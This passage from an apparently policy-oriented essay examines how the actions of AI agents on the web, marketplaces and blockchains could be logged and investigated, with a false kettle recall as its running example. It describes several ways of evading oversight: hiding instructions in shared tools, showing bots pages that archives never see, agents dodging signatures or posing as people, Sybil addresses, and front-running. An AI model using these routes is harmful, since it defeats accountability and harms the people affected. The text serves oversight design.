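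Deleting records early also hampers the investigation of slow harm, but it makes little difference to the investigation of an accident reported the next day. The kettle marketplace could keep records of price changes for years and records of reads for weeks, and stop deleting the relevant reads as soon as it received a credible complaint. The CAT's operators may now delete data after five years, although brokers must keep some of the same information for six.

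If records stay with the people who made them and an authority requests them only when necessary, a thief can't take everything at once. But the authority works more slowly and loses the ability to find patterns that nobody has suspected, because it can't ask two sellers about collusion until something points to those two. A request may also warn the suspect. The SEC acknowledges that removing foreign customers' details could delay "swift and covert actions", and a seller that learns of an inquiry could stop the conduct or lose its log. In the kettle case, the marketplace would be a better local record-keeper than the sellers.

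A warrant requirement would best protect innocent people's records from speculative searches, but it would rule out the searches for which the CAT is most useful. FINRA screens the whole market for spoofing without suspecting anyone in particular, so it couldn't justify a warrant for every customer. The CAT requires only a regulatory purpose, which permits such screening but protects privacy less. Its operators log every query, which may deter misuse by officials, but only if somebody outside the investigation checks the logs. One compromise would allow automatic screening of agents' writes with codes in place of names, but require a court's approval to see the names or what the agents read. Neither a warrant nor a purpose requirement would protect the records from theft.

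The operator could go further and seal the logs, encrypting each day's reads with a separate key and splitting that key between two outside bodies, such as a regulator and a sellers' association. After an incident, the two bodies would open only the days in question. This works well when someone notices the damage, such as a cancelled hotel room or a corrupted database row, but less well for collusion, which buyers may never notice. A marketplace that left its price changes unsealed could still spot two sellers' prices rising together and ask to open the records of those sellers' reads.

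Sealing would also prevent routine searches for intruders. The State Department discovered the theft of its emails in 2023 because its staff regularly searched a log of reads. A sealed log would have been useless to them until they knew about the theft. An exception could let each customer search the records of who read its own data, as the department did, while other customers' records stay sealed.

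## Media that nobody operates: the web and public blockchains

The web as a whole is an *open medium*, a shared environment that no single organisation operates. Each site has an owner and a host, but if one company's agent publishes a page, and another company's agent reads it and then cancels an order somewhere else, no operator handles the whole sequence. In a marketplace, one company holds the log, so it can seal the log, shorten it or hand part of it to a regulator.

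Reid and colleagues found that nobody is in a position to monitor such environments by default. They suggest that willing organisations could pool their observations or use statistics to work from partial data, but these methods are at an early stage and nobody has settled who would run them. Agent identifiers are also voluntary, so they cover only agents whose deployers adopt a common standard, and no participant can compel the others to use them.

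Websites once had a similar problem with security certificates, which became nearly universal after Let's Encrypt began issuing them automatically and for free. Reid and colleagues think a standards body with government funding might do the same for agents' credentials, but no such body has taken on the job.

Agents write more and more of what other agents use. Reid and colleagues cite UK AI Security Institute research on tools that developers publish online for agents to call. The share of tools showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later.

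### One page and its readers

Suppose that on Monday an AI agent writing for a small product-review blog mistakenly reports on a new page that the K200 kettle has been recalled as a fire risk. On Wednesday a hotel chain's AI purchasing agent searches for the kettle, reads the page and cancels an order for 2,000. On Thursday the blog's owner corrects the page.

Several companies may have part of the record, including a *content delivery network*, a company that delivers stored copies of a site's pages to visitors.

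| Company | What it could record | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The blog's host | The account that published the page, the time, and earlier versions if it keeps them | Readers who received a copy from somebody else's server |
| Content delivery network | The time and network address of each request, and any signature attached | Who sent the agent, and what it did next |
| Search engine | The search terms, the results and its own copy of the page | What the agent did with the results |
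| Web archive | The page's text on the days it made a copy | Versions between copies, and who read the page on the blog |
| The hotel agent's model provider | The page's text as the agent passed it to the model, and the model's reply | Who wrote the page |

Even if all five companies cooperated, they might be unable to trace how the false recall spread. Search engines often summarise pages, and if the agent acted on a summary, it never sent the blog a request. Another site might repeat the false recall in its own words, and a third agent might read it there, with no record linking the two pages. A model developer might also collect the page as training data, and the false recall could then influence agents months later that had never read the page.

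The companies' records would also be hard to join, because the host logs an account, the network logs an address and the model provider logs a customer. Each company decides when to delete its own records.

The model provider can come closest to an operator's position. If the blog's agent and the hotel's agent use the same company's model, that company handles both the writing and the reading of the page. However, it may have agreed not to keep a customer's data, and it receives no data from deployers that run models on their own hardware.

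### The network in front of a quarter of websites

Cloudflare is the largest content delivery network by number of websites served. According to W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Cloudflare for websites* (2026), 23.9% of all websites used it on 16 July. Cloudflare (2026) puts its share at about 20% of the web. Neither figure is a share of all web traffic, but Cloudflare handled an average of more than 81 million requests a second in 2025.

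That is about 7 trillion requests a day. A log with one line per request would reach 154 trillion lines in 22 days, which is as many events as the US stock market's audit trail collected in all of 2024. At the audit trail's rate of 88 cents per million entries, a year's log would cost about $2.2 billion. Many of these requests are for images and other parts of pages, so a log of only the pages agents read would be much smaller.

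Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half the traffic to its customers' sites is now automated, and that AI agents are the fastest-growing part. The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots* gives a figure of 57%. Cloudflare Radar's statistics page, *Worldwide Overview*, measures bots' share of requests for HTML pages only, and bots include search engine crawlers as well as agents.

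*Building an open Agentic Internet*, by Cloudflare employees Galilee, Papper and Galloni, describes the company as sitting "in the middle of all of this by design". Cloudflare could keep something close to an operator log of reads for pages on its customers' sites. But about three-quarters of websites don't use Cloudflare, and a single company's history of what agents read on the sites that do would raise the same objections as any other central record of reading.

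### Web Bot Auth: how an agent can sign its requests

A log of requests is more useful if it shows which agent made each one. Websites now identify automated visitors mainly by network address and by a line of text in which the visitor names its software. Anyone can copy that text, and one network address may serve many customers of the same cloud company.

Web Bot Auth replaces these with a signature. Meunier and Major (2026) describe the method in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft that an IETF working group has adopted but not yet finished. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google.

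The agent's provider publishes a public key at a web address. With each request, the agent sends that address and a signature made with the matching private key. The website receiving the request, or the network in front of it, fetches the public key and checks the signature. The address identifies the agent and stays the same when the provider changes keys.

A valid signature on a request, like one on a log, doesn't show who runs the agent or whether it is harmless. Meunier and Major also advise against tying a key to an individual, because websites could use it to track that person. They prefer keys that represent a company or a role. An investigator who found the hotel agent's signature might therefore learn only the name of the company that supplied its software.

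The signature could also be weak evidence of what the agent read. The draft allows an agent to sign only the name of the site it is visiting. Until that signature expires, anyone who obtains it can attach it to a request for any page on the same site. The signature would have to cover the page's full address to prove that the hotel's agent asked for the recall page. The website would also need to save the public key, since providers stop publishing old keys when they replace them.

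The larger problem is that signing is voluntary. Meunier and Major note that most web requests carry no signature, and that a website can't infer anything about a sender from a missing one. An agent can also abandon its web address and start again with a new one. The method is for honest agents that want websites to recognise them.

Websites can reward agents for identifying themselves with signatures. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a list of agents that the company recognises by their signatures, and The Next Web reports that Cloudflare argues losing trusted status across so many sites would be a serious deterrent. But The Next Web also reports that, from 15 September, new sites on Cloudflare would block agents by default on pages with advertising. This gives developers a reason not to identify their agents, as in Amazon's disputes over shopping assistants.

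Two other Cloudflare projects would affect the record in opposite ways. The first is a token that lets a site vouch for a visitor anonymously, so the visitor's agent can enter other sites without revealing whose it is. This protects privacy but gives investigators less evidence. The second lets sites charge agents for pages. According to Galilee and colleagues, each payment produces a receipt, so the publisher can prove which agent fetched which page and the agent can prove that it paid. Publishers and deployers would both have a commercial reason to keep these receipts, but free pages would not produce any.

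### Wikipedia keeps edits and forgets readers

Parts of the web do have an operator that has long kept records. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, stores every edit as a numbered version of the article, with the time and the editor's account name. Anyone can compare versions going back many years, although administrators can hide some, for example to remove private information.

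The Foundation restricts other data more tightly. A small group of trusted volunteers can look up the network addresses behind accounts' edits to investigate abuse, but only for 90 days after an edit. The Foundation also normally deletes, aggregates or anonymises its records of individual readers within 90 days. It publishes how often people and automated programs view each article, but not who they are.

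If an agent added the false recall to a Wikipedia article, an investigator could find the edit years later. English Wikipedia requires approved bots to name the person who runs them, but an agent that edits through an ordinary account may not reveal that it is an agent. After 90 days, investigators generally could not trace the account to a network address or find out which agents had read the article. Many agents never appear in the reader records, because they read a copy of the encyclopedia that their deployers downloaded.

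The version numbers partly make up for this. The hotel chain could log the number of the version its agent read, and an investigator could match that number to the public edit without any record of readers from Wikipedia. The numbered price listings suggested for the kettle marketplace would work the same way, and Wikipedia shows that a very large site can provide such numbers. This also protects readers, because each deployer holds only its own reading history.

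### How browsers forced certificates into public logs

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, shows that a record can become almost universal without a single operator. Browsers use a certificate to check that they have reached the real owner of a web address. Companies called certificate authorities issue the certificates, and browsers traditionally accepted one from any authority they trusted. In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued themselves hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google. Google had no list of issued certificates to check, so it couldn't easily discover the false one.

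Certificate Transparency creates that list in four steps:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a version of it to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed, dated promise to add the entry, typically within 24 hours.
3. The authority normally puts these promises inside the finished certificate.
4. The browser looks for promises from at least two logs, and refuses to connect normally if they are missing.

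The fourth step makes the others effective. Google's Chrome browser has required logging for certificates issued since the end of April 2018, and Apple introduced a similar rule later that year. Websites have no use for certificates that their visitors' browsers reject, so authorities had to log the certificates they issued. Several organisations run the logs, which use Merkle trees so that outsiders can detect removed or changed entries.

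Somebody still has to check the entries. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority issued 12 certificates without Cloudflare's permission for 1.1.1.1, an internet address the company uses for a public service. The certificates appeared in public logs, but Cloudflare didn't learn of them until September 2025.

Websites could turn away agents that don't sign their requests or whose keys aren't in a public log. But an agent can avoid this rule by pretending to be a person, because people don't have signatures and so a website can't demand one from every visitor. Browsers don't have this problem when they check websites, since they can demand a certificate from every secure site.

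The reading agent's software could instead reject any page whose latest version is missing from a public log, which is closer to what browsers do. This would probably fail for ordinary pages, since almost none would be in the log at first and an agent that ignored most of the web would be of little use. Browsers had an easier task because a few of them serve nearly everybody and there were relatively few certificate authorities to persuade.

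Tools for agents are a more promising place to start. Reid and colleagues describe how an attacker could hide instructions in a popular shared tool, which would pass them to agents at dozens of unconnected organisations. They propose that publishers sign each release and that agents check the signature before using the tool. If the major agent developers also required each release to be in a public log, publishers would have a strong reason to comply. Investigators could then see when the tool changed.

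Such a log would cover only writes. Certificate Transparency doesn't record which websites people visit, and a public log of everything agents read would be far more intrusive than a private one.

### What a public blockchain leaves out

A public blockchain is a ledger that thousands of independent computers copy and check. Programs send it transactions, such as payments and trades. The computers add these in batches called blocks, each containing a hash of the previous block. Anyone can see every confirmed transaction, its position in the order and the account, or *address*, that sent it. As a record of writes, the ledger is more complete and harder to alter than most operators' logs.

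Reading a public blockchain leaves no trace on the ledger. A deployer can keep a full copy on its own machine, where its agent can consult any part without sending a request. Other agents send their queries to companies that run copies for customers. Those companies could log the queries, but the blockchain doesn't require them to.

The ledger also omits transactions that never make it into a block. On Ethereum, a new transaction usually waits a few seconds in a pool that other programs can inspect. Suppose one agent offers to buy a digital token for up to $1.05. A second agent sees the pending offer, pays a higher fee to buy tokens first at $1.00, and sells them once the first agent's purchase has pushed up the price. The ledger would record all three trades in order, which looks suspicious, but it would not record that the second agent had read the pending offer.

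A sender can also replace a pending transaction by sending another with the same sequence number and a higher fee. An agent could announce a large purchase, wait for other programs to raise their prices, and then substitute a trivial payment. If the replacement is confirmed first, the ledger never includes the original. The US stock market's audit trail, by contrast, would keep a cancelled order. Research groups save pending transactions that reach their computers, but senders can avoid this by sending transactions privately to the firms that assemble blocks.

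Finally, an address is a label derived from a cryptographic key. One agent can create thousands of addresses and appear to be many agents, which Reid and colleagues discuss as a *Sybil attack*. A permanent record therefore keeps writes from being altered, but it doesn't establish which agent made them or how they influenced other agents.

### What web archives still preserve

If a web page has changed and the agent's deployer didn't keep a copy, an archive may have one. The largest public web archive is the Wayback Machine, run by the Internet Archive, a non-profit library. The Wayback Machine passed one trillion saved pages in October 2025. Its copies are dated, and a site's owner can't quietly rewrite them because the archive is independent of the site.

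But the Wayback Machine copies most pages only occasionally. If it copied the blog on Sunday and again on Friday, it would have missed the false recall, which was online from Monday to Thursday. It is even less likely to capture an instruction that an attacker adds to a page for only an hour.

An archive may also have a different version of a page from the one the agent received. Galilee and colleagues describe a Cloudflare service called Markdown for Agents, which gives agents a simplified text version of a page. Meunier and Major list providing different content to bots as one use of signed requests. A site could use the same technique to show agents text that neither people nor archives see.

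Publishers have recently made the Internet Archive less complete. They fear that AI companies they have blocked will collect their articles from archived copies instead. In August 2025 Reddit said it would limit the archive's Wayback Machine to its home page, which excludes the discussions. *The New York Times* began blocking the archive's crawler later that year, and *The Guardian* restricted access to its articles. In January 2026 Nieman Lab, a Harvard-based publication about journalism, counted 241 news sites whose instructions for crawlers excluded at least one of the archive's. About 87% of the sites belonged to one company, USA Today Co., so far fewer than 241 publishers had made that decision.

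Agents may well consult these sources, so the loss matters for investigators. Publishers could reduce it by giving copies to the archive to hold privately for several years. This would preserve the evidence and meet the publishers' objection to free copies, although they would have to trust the archive to keep the copies private.

### Whether the gap is tolerable

The web arguably doesn't need an operator log if deployers record what their agents read. If the hotel chain saved the page's address, the time and the text its agent received, it would have better evidence than the blog's host or an archive could supply. The investigator would then need only the host's record of who published the page. Reid and colleagues similarly want agents to log outside tools' responses in a form that lets investigators reconstruct a chain of events.

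The hotel chain was the victim, so it has a strong reason to save and share this evidence. But deployer logs have the same weaknesses on the web as elsewhere, since some deployers profit from staying silent and some hobbyists keep no logs. Chan and colleagues add that a deployer may not store its agent's inputs, to protect users' privacy.

Deployers' logs are also better for finding the source of a mistake than for finding who else that source affected. The hotel chain can trace its mistake to the blog, but it can't tell who else read the page. If the page had contained a malicious instruction, investigators would want to warn the other readers quickly. Only the host or its content delivery network might have a list of requests, and many of the entries would be anonymous. A public warning with the page's address, or a hash of its text, would let deployers search their own logs without revealing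 everything their agents had read.

The opposing argument is that harmful activity will move to wherever nobody records it. If the kettle marketplace starts logging every price lookup, the two sellers could publish their planned prices on their own websites and have their agents read each other's sites. The marketplace would have no record of those reads.

How much activity would move to unrecorded sites probably depends on what the agents need. The kettle sellers can coordinate elsewhere, but they have to return to the marketplace to change their prices and reach its customers, so its log would still show both prices rising. An agent that spreads malicious instructions or passes on stolen data needs only a page that other agents will read. It can easily leave a recorded site for an unrecorded one, so requiring operators to keep records would do much less to expose it.
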